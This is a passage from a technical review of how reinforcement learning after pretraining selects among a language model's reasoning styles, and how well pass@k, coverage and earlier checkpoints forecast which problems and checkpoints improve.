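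The first two runs are puzzling because they began with similar shares and the same style was the most accurate in both. Under the softmax growth law, one possible reason is that the size of the accuracy lead matters as well as its direction. Suppose, using invented success rates, that tagged code succeeds 30 percent of the time, TinyGSM code succeeds 35 percent of the time, and the remaining tenth of rollouts never succeeds. The early push is then 0.28 × 0.066, or about 0.018, for TinyGSM code and 0.62 × 0.016, or about 0.010, for tagged code. If TinyGSM code succeeds only 32 percent of the time, the pushes become 0.012 and 0.015, so tagged code, the more common style, gets the larger one.

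This explanation must be incomplete, because accuracy dropped in the second run and exact gradient ascent never lowers the average reward. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode. When they replaced PPO with GRPO, training selected the same style and they saw a similar collapse.

The 1B results are harder to explain from how often each style appeared, or how often it was correct, before reinforcement learning. In the run with all three collections, prose took over even though it started out rarer than the code styles and less accurate than TinyGSM code. Prose also beat the more accurate TinyGSM code when the 1B model had seen only those two styles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, prose had more room to improve during training, and its initial success rate understated the reward it would earn later.

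Measuring style frequencies again partway through a run helps predict which style training will select, but it can also mislead. In one GRPO run on a 150M model, prose seemed about to become the dominant style. Then accuracy dropped, the model switched to TinyGSM code, and accuracy recovered.

The training method also affects how far one style takes over. Zhao and colleagues tried Expert Iteration, in which they sampled 64 solutions to each problem, kept the distinct correct ones, and fine-tuned the original base model on them. After three rounds, the mix of styles had shifted only slightly toward TinyGSM code. They think the shift was small because every round restarted from the same base model.

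### How a minority style can take over

In a much simpler task, a minority style can win completely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small models to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. Some pretraining examples included the running product after each number, while the rest gave only the answer. With lists of 50 numbers, the models easily learned the long method but never learned to give the answer directly, so their short responses were right half the time by chance.

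When a quarter of the examples were long, the pretrained model wrote long responses in a quarter of its rollouts. Suppose that training then keeps only the correct rollouts and teaches the model to imitate them. All the long responses survive and half the short ones do, so the odds of a long response double. If p is the share of long responses before a round, the share afterward is

$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

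Starting from 25 percent, this gives 40, 57, 73 and 84 percent after rounds one through four. The first round's result equals the share among correct starting rollouts, which is also the optimum under a vanishing KL penalty from the starting checkpoint. Later rounds go beyond that limit because each one starts from the newly trained model, and short responses still fail half the time. A forecast based on shares among correct starting rollouts can therefore be far too low for a long run.

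An audit that sampled this model at temperature zero would have missed the long style, which reinforcement learning then made universal. A quarter of the model's responses were long at a temperature of 1, but all were short at zero. The opening token can begin a response in either style, and after that token, stopping is more likely than continuing unless long responses make up more than a third of the total.

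Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the base model on grade-school problems, only 5 percent of which included step-by-step reasoning, then used GRPO. Responses grew longer, and accuracy quickly reached that of a model fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning for every problem. But including a style in the training data does not guarantee that reinforcement learning will amplify it. When they trained three small models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with the steps shown in 10 percent of examples, none learned the long method during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed.

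### Routing by problem type

In these experiments, one style took over almost everywhere. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that training can also leave a model with several styles, each used on the problems it suits.

The problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around at 11, with an arbitrary symbol in place of each number. In an evaluation problem, the model must find the result from a starting value and a list of steps. In an inversion problem, it must find the starting value from the result and the steps. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order, which suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes them from last to first, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but using the less suitable one requires carrying an unknown through the algebra.

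Krishnamurthy and colleagues planted the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, on 2,048 solutions to problems with two to five steps. One version learned only forward reasoning, another only backward reasoning, and a third learned both, with the method chosen at random for each problem. They then trained each version with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. Accuracy on problems of that length changed as follows:

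| Methods in the fine-tuning data | All problems | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% → 58.3% | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 24.5% → 50.8% | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 47.0% → 95.7% | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model with both methods learned to use forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems, mostly within about 40 training steps. Later gains came from carrying out the chosen method more reliably. The models with only one method barely improved on the problems that method didn't suit.

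Krishnamurthy and colleagues then changed the mix of training problems. When 50, 75 or 90 percent were evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose or fell accordingly. They call this a side effect of routing, meaning that the model learned which method goes with which problem and the total followed the mix. If training had made forward reasoning more likely in general, its use on inversion problems would have risen too. Someone counting only the total in the 90 percent run would miss the routing and conclude that training had amplified forward reasoning.

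An auditor who measured only the pooled rate of forward reasoning would have recorded no change. With equal numbers of the two problem types, forward reasoning made up about half of the rollouts both before and after training, because it rose from half to nearly all of the responses on one type and fell from half to almost none on the other.

Averaging the reward advantage over all prompts, as a standard audit does, doesn't fix the problem. The success rates of the single-method models give a rough estimate of what each method earns. Forward reasoning has an advantage of 0.971 − 0.119, or +0.85, on evaluation problems and 0.107 − 0.389, or −0.28, on inversion problems. The pooled averages are then:

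| Evaluation problems in the training mix | Pooled reward advantage of forward reasoning | Share of forward reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.29 | about 50% |
| 75% | +0.57 | about 75% |
| 90% | +0.74 | about 90% |

In the even mix, forward reasoning stayed at half of all rollouts, but a forecast from the pooled advantage would have put it well above half. Calculating the advantage separately for each problem type gives the correct forecast in all three cases.

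Both the base rate and the reward advantage are therefore worth estimating separately for each problem type before pooling. The types should be recognizable from the prompt, since the model can't choose a behavior based on information it doesn't have. If a behavior earns more reward than the alternatives on some types and less on others, the natural forecast is that its overall frequency will move toward the share of problems where it helps.

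But routing isn't guaranteed. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the final average reward of the model with both methods dropped from 97 percent to 54 percent, about what the single-method models achieved. The model may have collapsed onto one method. When they also doubled the KL penalty, the reward returned to 96 percent. Zhao and colleagues' models may have settled on one style because grade-school word problems are so similar that one style was best on nearly all of them.

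### The key and the hammer

Even the right style for a situation can disappear if the model rarely tries it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their puzzle game to study this and wrote 9 million games as pretraining data for models with 10.7 million parameters.

A typical game has a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. In a normal game, the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed key looks the same in both cases. If the lock changes in a fraction ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures of the key is

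$$B(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With ν at 5 percent, B is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. If only one try is left, the hammer works with probability B and the key with probability 0.8(1 − B), so the hammer is better once B exceeds about 44 percent. An ideal player would therefore try the key twice, then switch to the hammer.

The player in the pretraining games did something different. It switched with probability B(k), splitting its choices in proportion to its belief, and the base models copied this closely. The hammer's share of the probability given to the two tools changed as follows during reinforcement learning:

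| How often the lock changes | Failures of the key | Ideal belief | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Training made the model's mixed choices more consistent, in favor of the option that earns more reward. But these three rows can't distinguish the reward hypothesis from the frequency hypothesis, because the better option was also the more common one each time. The base model chose each option in proportion to its belief that the option was right, and the belief at which switching earns more reward is close to 50 percent, so the two hypotheses almost always make the same prediction here.

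Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues separated the effects of reward and frequency by making the right switch, from the key to the hammer, rare. They mixed in games by a player who kept trying the key until the fourth failure, when it was too late for switching to matter. At the mildest setting, the switch appeared in only 1 of 23 decisions after two failures (about 4 percent). The model still learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs when GRPO used groups of 4 or 16 rollouts, as the reward hypothesis predicts.

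When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training also cut the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, even though the hammer won 57 percent of the time at that point, compared with 34 percent for another try with the key.

Growth laws that treat each decision separately predict a slow rise in this case. The decline probably comes from shared weights. The key works in most games, so training keeps rewarding its use, and those updates also make the key more likely after two failures, where it is the worse choice. Successes with the hammer could counteract this, but they are too rare. An auditor who finds that a rare behavior has a positive reward advantage therefore can't assume that training will preserve it.

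With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch at the 1-in-232 level. The prediction, based on the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won, had been 15.1 runs.

### Why larger groups can do worse

With a fixed budget of 102,400 rollouts, runs with larger groups were less likely to learn the switch. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare success, but the budget then covers fewer groups, and a second success in the same group adds little to what the model learns from the first.

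An example shows the tradeoff. Suppose that a rollout on a changed lock has a 2 percent chance of switching and winning (an invented figure), and that 5 percent of locks have changed. The last column gives the actual results at the 1-in-23 level:

| Group size | Groups with a changed lock | Chance that such a group contains a success | Expected successful groups | Runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
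| 4 | 1,280 | 7.8% | 99 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 320 | 27.6% | 88 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 80 | 72.6% | 58 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 20 | 99.4% | 20 | 1 of 10 |

When successes are rare within a group, the group's size hardly matters. Once a typical group contains several successes, making it larger wastes rollouts that could be used on other problems.

Runs also succeed more often if the model sees the same problems again. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed each of 400 problems eight times, runs with groups of 256 went from 1 success in 10 to 10 in 10, though this also took eight times as many rollouts. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts from the base model made the switch less likely. Without restarts, 9 of 10 random seeds led to the switch, but with eight short runs per seed, only 3 did.

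When a run succeeded, the model had usually learned to switch tools as a general skill that covered all nine pairs of obstacles and tools in the test. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet the probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. A base rate measured on that obstacle alone would have been almost useless for forecasting this, so a forecaster would have had to count successes across all the obstacles that shared the skill.

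### Styles that were not in the data

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, describe a case where the winning style was not in the training data, unlike in the earlier cases. They pretrained a small model on a game of rewriting strings of letters, in which every move applied a single rule, such as turning "ae" into "c" or "bc" into "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter, and on the harder problems it didn't have room to write out every move.

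The model began to combine moves, for instance turning "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts were valid but never appeared in pretraining, and they eventually became more common than single moves. The base model had failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the hardest problems.

The result still depended on the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets in which moves that shorten the string were about equally common, but these moves often followed each other in one dataset and were more scattered in the other. The model pretrained on the dataset with consecutive moves later developed many more shortcuts. Counting individual moves would have missed this difference, so an audit of a multi-step skill should also count how often the steps occur together.

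The way GRPO uses failures also mattered. For one group of G rollouts with n successes, let k₊ be the number of successes that contain some feature and k₋ the number of failures that contain it. Adding up the advantages shows that GRPO pushes the feature in proportion to

$$\frac{k_+}{n} - \frac{k_-}{G-n}$$

This is the feature's share among successes minus its share among failures. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and four of six failures. GRPO pushes it down, because 0.50 − 0.67 is negative. A method that trains only on the successes would train the model to copy it. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this difference. A model trained only on its own correct rollouts tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

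They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, after fine-tuning it on single steps only. GRPO again produced valid shortcuts, including one that was neither in the fine-tuning data nor necessary during training. This conflicts somewhat with Krishnamurthy and colleagues, who found that their model learned to chain problems together only if the fine-tuning data contained some examples of chaining. The tasks differ enough that both results could be right, but neither supports a general rule about which combinations training can discover.

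Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found both kinds of change in one task. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning examples, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, training amplified correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favored. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

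### From small models to large ones

Small models let researchers change one thing at a time and repeat a run often enough to separate cause from luck. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared thirteen recipes across 910 training runs. In every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted success better than the number of successful rollouts or problems. A developer could not train this many models if each run took weeks on hundreds of GPUs. Small-model experiments are therefore good evidence about mechanisms, such as how a rare style can win and how useful behaviors are lost when they are too rare.

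Experiments on small models are much weaker evidence about which style will win in a large model. Zhao and colleagues' 150M and 1B models settled on different styles after pretraining on the same data, so even a sevenfold increase in size was enough to change the result. Shen and colleagues had more success forecasting performance. In their chess models, which ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token) was a good predictor of performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, but this forecast doesn't identify the style behind that performance.

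Styles are also easier to count in artificial tasks than in ordinary use. A rollout in the arithmetic experiments reasons forward or backward, whereas a large model may mix code, prose, checking and guessing in one response. The threshold of about 35 successful groups may not carry over either, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' fit across recipes failed to predict results for model sizes it hadn't included. They tried the game on OLMo-3-7B but could not test the count there, because even the final instruction-tuned version won only 60 percent of normal games, mostly because it made invalid moves.

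## What does the starting model's pass@k predict?

Counting a style of reasoning takes a definition and a reliable way to label each rollout. Many forecasts avoid this work by counting only correct answers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled rollouts solves a problem. If the model solves it in a fraction s of its rollouts, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k$$

Pass@k has the same form as the chance that a behavior appears in a group of k samples, where the behavior is success. For GRPO with groups of eight, a problem's pass@8 is therefore the chance that a group contains at least one success to reinforce. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

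Average pass@k can distinguish two models with the same pass@1. Suppose one model solves each problem in 10 percent of its rollouts, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10 percent, but the first has a pass@64 of 99.9 percent and the second's is still 10 percent. GRPO can improve the first model, because 57 percent of its groups of eight rollouts contain both successes and failures. The second model never produces such a group, so it gets no training signal.

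### Estimating pass@k

An auditor doesn't know s and has to estimate pass@k from n rollouts, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula in place of s gives an answer that is too low on average. The usual estimator, which Qu credits to the 2021 paper *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoids this by considering every possible set of k rollouts out of the n:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

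The denominator is the number of sets of k rollouts that can be chosen from n, and the numerator is the number of those sets that contain only failures. Suppose 2 of 10 rollouts are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 sets of five, 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8 percent. The simple formula with s = 0.2 gives 67.2 percent.

Estimating pass@k requires at least k rollouts per problem, and preferably several times as many. With exactly k rollouts, a problem's estimate is 100 percent if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 256 rollouts and k = 64, one success gives an estimate of 25 percent and two give 44 percent. A single lucky rollout can therefore change one problem's estimate a lot, although averaging over hundreds of problems removes much of this noise.

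### Access to an answer, not a way of reasoning

Pass@k can help forecast a score, but it can't show which behaviors training will strengthen. It counts a success whatever method produced it, so a model that solves a problem half the time by direct calculation has the same pass@k as one that solves it half the time by working backward. When k is large, pass@k can also be nearly the same for models that succeed at very different rates. Pass@256 is above 99.9 percent whether a model solves a problem in 5 percent of rollouts or 50 percent.

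Guessing inflates pass@k. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of being right on each try but a pass@1024 of 64 percent. Real models don't guess uniformly, but flawed reasoning can also reach the right number by luck. Qu recommends reading a random sample of the successful rollouts and reporting the share with invalid reasoning.

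The grading program can cause the same problem. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, warn that even rare false acceptances matter when a model is sampled many times. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, then 8,192 rollouts will produce at least one false success on 56 percent of the problems that the model can't solve.

Graders also reject correct answers. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2025) lists seven ways rule-based graders go wrong. Some reject a set of numbers in a different order from the answer key, or a boxed answer without "Answer" before it. If the model always uses a format the grader rejects, more sampling won't help, and an easy problem can look impossible.

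### Curves that cross

The argument for pass@k as a predictor began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after training. As Qu summarizes the result, trained models do much better with one attempt, but the starting models often catch up when both get many attempts. This suggests that training turns rare successes into reliable ones. The starting model's pass@k at large k would then be a rough ceiling on what training could achieve.

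Wu and colleagues also found crossing curves with ProRL-1.5B, a model that had an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. Its starting checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is not a raw base model because its developers had already fine-tuned it on long reasoning traces. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12 to 96 percent, but both models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised the one-attempt rate from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the starting checkpoint reached 40 percent and the trained model 30.

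The starting model's pass@k is only an approximate ceiling for the trained model. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest budget that Wu and colleagues tried. The ceiling can also be far too high. With 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, the starting checkpoint solved 93.3 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 83.3 percent.

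The ceiling also doesn't apply to every kind of training. Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in two separate runs, one with SFT and one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On the Minerva benchmark, SFT raised pass@256 from the base model's 63.2 percent to 66.9 percent. DAPO lowered it to 55.2 percent, even though the DAPO model was better with a single attempt.

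### Ranking checkpoints before training

Crossing pass@k curves show how models compare after reinforcement learning. A more useful test is whether pass@k measured before reinforcement learning identifies the checkpoints that will do best afterwards. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, with hundreds of trained models and more than a million GPU-hours.

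They started from two instruction-tuned models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, and fine-tuned many versions of each. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of examples and passes over them. In another, they varied which examples they used, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. They then applied GRPO to every version and recorded its average pass@1 on seven math benchmarks. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each predictor and that final score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

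| Starting model and what varied | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@64 before GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, amount of fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than the ordinary score in all four comparisons. The ordinary score was misleading because some kinds of fine-tuning raised it without preparing the model for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning for eight passes over the same examples gave a higher score than two passes before GRPO, but a lower one afterward. Training on the shortest examples also raised the score quickly but led to weaker final models. Kang and colleagues think too much fine-tuning narrows what the model tries, which limits exploration during reinforcement learning.

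Predicting the final score was harder than predicting the ranking. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the checkpoints and used it to predict the other half. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 explained 92 percent of the variation in final scores for Llama and 98 percent for Mistral. When the amount of fine-tuning varied, it explained only 57 percent for Mistral, with a standard error of 32 points. The model's loss on fine-tuning examples it hadn't seen explained 79 percent in that case, but that loss isn't comparable between models fine-tuned on different datasets.

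Each of these correlations is across versions of a single model trained with a single reinforcement learning recipe, so they don't show that pass@64 can be used to choose between Llama and Mistral. Kang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base. Fine-tuning on more examples raised its score substantially, but all the versions ended up at about the same level after GRPO, so there was almost no ranking to predict.

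*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* provides weaker evidence about checkpoints that have had no fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before GRPO tended to have higher pass@k afterward, on both grade-school and competition problems. The researchers describe this trend but give no correlation coefficient.

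A trend like this is easy to find because later checkpoints have seen more text and are better at nearly everything. In the same experiments, a higher starting level didn't guarantee a larger gain. A 4-billion-parameter model was better at competition problems than the 1-billion-parameter model before GRPO, but GRPO didn't improve it more. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from GRPO much larger.

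Results for the earliest checkpoints also depended on the random seed. For a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2 to 18 percent with one seed. With another, pass@1 barely rose and pass@32 fell. The training reward looked nearly identical in both runs. The main results use the favorable seeds, so the trend better reflects what GRPO can do with a checkpoint than what a developer should expect from one run.

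### The theory of coverage

Coverage is the probability that a model assigns to good responses, however rarely it produces them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn it into a precise quantity by comparing the model π̂ with a reference distribution π that contains good responses:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

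Cov_N is the share of the reference's responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference, so lower is better. In the simplest case, each problem has one good response and the reference always gives it. The model's probability of giving that response is then its success rate, so Cov_N is the share of problems that the model solves at most once in N tries on average, which N attempts are likely to miss. Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work well with about N samples.

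Pretraining loss is a poor substitute for pass@k because it measures an average. Suppose model A makes every good response 100 times less likely than the reference model does. Model B matches the reference on 90 percent of good responses but makes the other 10 percent 10²⁰ times less likely. Both have the same loss because the average natural logarithm of the ratio is 4.6 for each. With 1,000 attempts, model A would produce nearly all the good responses that the reference reliably gives, but model B would miss a tenth of them. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. Coverage sometimes got worse while the loss kept improving, and coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did at large N.

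The connection to reinforcement learning is less certain. Chen and colleagues prove their result for best-of-N sampling and write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also consider the consequences for reinforcement learning unclear. In their simplified model, training speed depends on how many problems have a correct response with probability at least α, for every value of α. Training is faster when that number falls more slowly as α rises.

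Pass@k at several values of k roughly shows the same distribution, since each k mainly picks out problems with success rates above about 1/k. Reporting pass@1, pass@8, pass@64 and pass@512 gives a much better picture of what GRPO can learn from than reporting a single large k. A problem the model solves once in 500 tries and one it solves once in five both raise pass@512, but with groups of eight, training would find successes on the second problem far sooner.

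### Which problems will improve?

Developers often predict which problems will improve, a finer forecast than ranking checkpoints requires. They do this, for example, when they discard training problems that the model always fails. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested such forecasts on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the fine-tuned checkpoint from which ProRL started, had eight later training runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with mathematical pretraining, had ten. Most were public reinforcement learning checkpoints from different groups.

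Duan sampled each starting model 256 times on most problems, and each trained model 64 times. The analysis covered problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10 percent of rollouts, which left 156 problems for the first model and 249 for the second. Duan measured the gain as the trained model's success rate minus the starting model's.

A forecast of gains can fail because the predictor is bad or because the gains are random. To tell these apart, Duan measured how well the training runs agreed with each other. Split the runs on one starting model into two halves, average the gains on each problem within each half, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of averages. The reliability of the average over all runs is then

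$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

and no predictor can be expected to correlate with that average by more than √R. If r were 0.68, for example, R would be 0.81 and this noise ceiling would be 0.90. Duan found ceilings of about 0.9 for both models, so different runs do tend to improve the same problems.

The starting success rate predicted little of this. (On a single problem, a higher success rate always means a higher pass@k, so using pass@64 instead would rank these problems in the same order.) Duan compared it with other predictors on the problems for which a larger model had found a correct solution, 127 for the first starting model and 191 for the second. The table gives their correlations with the average gain:

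| Predictor | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's success rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Log-probability it gives to a correct solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Success rate of a 7B model from the same family | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Dividing the square of a predictor's correlation by the square of the ceiling gives the share of the predictable variation that the predictor captures. The starting success rate captured about 4 percent for the first model and 10 percent for the second. The best predictors available before training captured only 30 and 24 percent, and combining them didn't help.

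A problem's final success rate is much easier to predict than its gain from training. On the first model's 156 rarely solved problems, the starting success rate had a correlation of 0.57 with the final rate but only 0.14 with the gain. On problems that the model already solved more than half the time, the correlations were 0.90 with the final rate and −0.79 with the gain. The second correlation is negative because a problem that starts at 95 percent can rise by at most 5 points.

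This also helps explain why Kang and colleagues found much higher correlations than Duan did. They predicted final scores rather than gains, and averaged over whole benchmarks, which smooths out differences between problems. Duan also looked only at problems within a narrow range of starting success rates, which tends to lower a correlation. A developer could reasonably use pass@64 to choose a checkpoint without being able to predict which problems it will learn to solve.

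### Why an old checkpoint predicts better

Duan best predicted a new run's gains by looking at which problems had improved in a checkpoint that another group trained from the same starting model. Across the two starting models, this beat the best signal from the starting model itself for 17 of the 18 runs. Its average correlation with a single run's gains was 0.52 for the first model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best starting-model signal.

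Part of this advantage came from how the gains were calculated. Both gains subtract the same estimate of the starting success rate. If that estimate happens to be too low on a problem, both trained models appear to have gained more there, which raises the correlation. When Duan used separate samples for the two subtractions, the checkpoint's correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28 but stayed above the starting model's 0.28 and 0.16.

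The gains seem to depend on the particular pairing of model and problem. On 152 problems that both starting models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25. Labels for topic, number of steps and the need for a key insight accounted for only 2 percent of the predictable variation. An existing checkpoint probably predicts gains better than a success rate measured before training because its own gains already reflect how training on some problems changes performance on others.

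A team that trains the same starting model repeatedly can therefore use its old checkpoints to make better forecasts. Duan suggests sampling the starting model and one such checkpoint a few dozen times per problem, then ranking the problems by the gain from the first to the second. A team training a new model for the first time has no such checkpoint. Duan's study also covers only small models and competition mathematics, so the size of the advantage may differ for larger models or other tasks.

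### Problems with no observed success

Duan left out problems that the starting model never solved. These are the hardest for a forecast based on counts, because zero successes doesn't mean zero probability. A problem that a model solves once in 2,000 tries has a 60 percent chance of producing no success in 1,024. (Importance sampling can sometimes estimate smaller probabilities without drawing so many rollouts.)

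Wu and colleagues compared the questions each model solved at least once before reinforcement learning with those it solved at least once afterward. The percentages below come from their counts, which cover up to 3,404 questions per model. Most sampling budgets were between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, but the OLMo comparison used 256.

| Trained model | Solved before, still solved after | Not solved before, solved after |
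|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 of 2,563 (93.2%) | 48 of 841 (5.7%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 of 2,771 (96.9%) | 26 of 633 (4.1%) |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 of 2,497 (99.1%) | 16 of 453 (3.5%) |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 of 865 (88.0%) | 83 of 682 (12.2%) |

A forecast of no change would have been right for most questions. But the table also shows that whether a question counts as "beyond the starting model's reach" depends on the sampling budget. OLMo had the smallest budget and the most turnover in both directions, so some of its apparent gains and losses are probably questions with low success rates that happened to be solved in one set of samples and not the other.

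For all four models, losses outnumbered gains. The gap can widen as training continues. When Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run on DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, pass@256 on one olympiad benchmark fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent over 300 steps. At step 30, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61. A forecast from pass@k therefore needs to account for the length of the run.

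Mayilvahanan and colleagues built MATH-Beyond from 53,682 competition problems, keeping those that a stronger model could solve but at least one smaller open model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Only 181 remained. Most are not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10. For each starting checkpoint, the test uses only the problems that checkpoint failed to solve.

| Starting checkpoint | Later training | Solved afterward in 1,024 attempts |
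|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 6 of 115 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL version 1, reinforcement learning | 9 of 115 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL version 2, reinforcement learning | 11 of 115 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Skywork-OR1, reinforcement learning | 21 of 99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Imitation of a stronger model | 66 of 112 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Imitation of a stronger model | 77 of 116 |

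Even the small gains from reinforcement learning may be partly due to selection. Problems count as unsolved because the starting checkpoint failed each one 1,024 times, and another 1,024 attempts at each by the same checkpoint would probably solve a few. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend measuring the starting model first and expect a result near zero. Subtracting that result from the trained model's would give a fairer measure of what training added.

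The imitation results show that models of this size can solve these problems. But the Qwen3 models began from different checkpoints and had different training, so their much larger gains don't isolate the effect of imitation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning fails here because it never finds the right approach on its own. They point to Skywork-OR1, which did best of the four models and was trained in a way that encouraged more varied sampling.

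### Known skills in new combinations

A pass@k of zero can be a poor reason to expect no improvement from reinforcement learning, because a model that never solves a problem may still be able to do every step of it. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions without showing them any combinations. According to Qu, reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and this ability transferred to new settings.

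Qu therefore proposes measuring two things before training. The first is whether the model ever produces complete solutions, which pass@k at a large k estimates. The second is whether it can carry out each step when told exactly what to do. Qu scores this by the weakest step, so a model that performs three steps with 99, 98 and 40 percent accuracy gets a score of 40 percent. The two measurements give three forecasts:

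- If both are high, reinforcement learning should make existing solutions more reliable.
- If the model knows the steps but rarely completes a solution, it may need worked examples or easier problems first.
- If both are low, it probably needs to learn the missing steps before reinforcement learning can help.

If a model solves the whole problem but fails its individual steps, Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. For example, the model may be using another method or have memorized the answer.

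Qu's experiment with string operations was a test of this scheme. Fine-tuning taught each of the three models, one of them already instruction-tuned, one operation or both, followed by 0, 100 or 300 worked examples that combined them. Every checkpoint then had the same GRPO training. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Operations taught separately | Worked combinations | Pass@64 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
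|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| One | 300 | 2.0–9.3% | 17.2–39.9% |
| Both | 0 | 0% | 0% for two models, 47.6% for Gemma |
| Both | 100 | 7.3–63.3% | 31.1–97.9% |
| Both | 300 | 53.3–98.7% | 86.8–98.9% |

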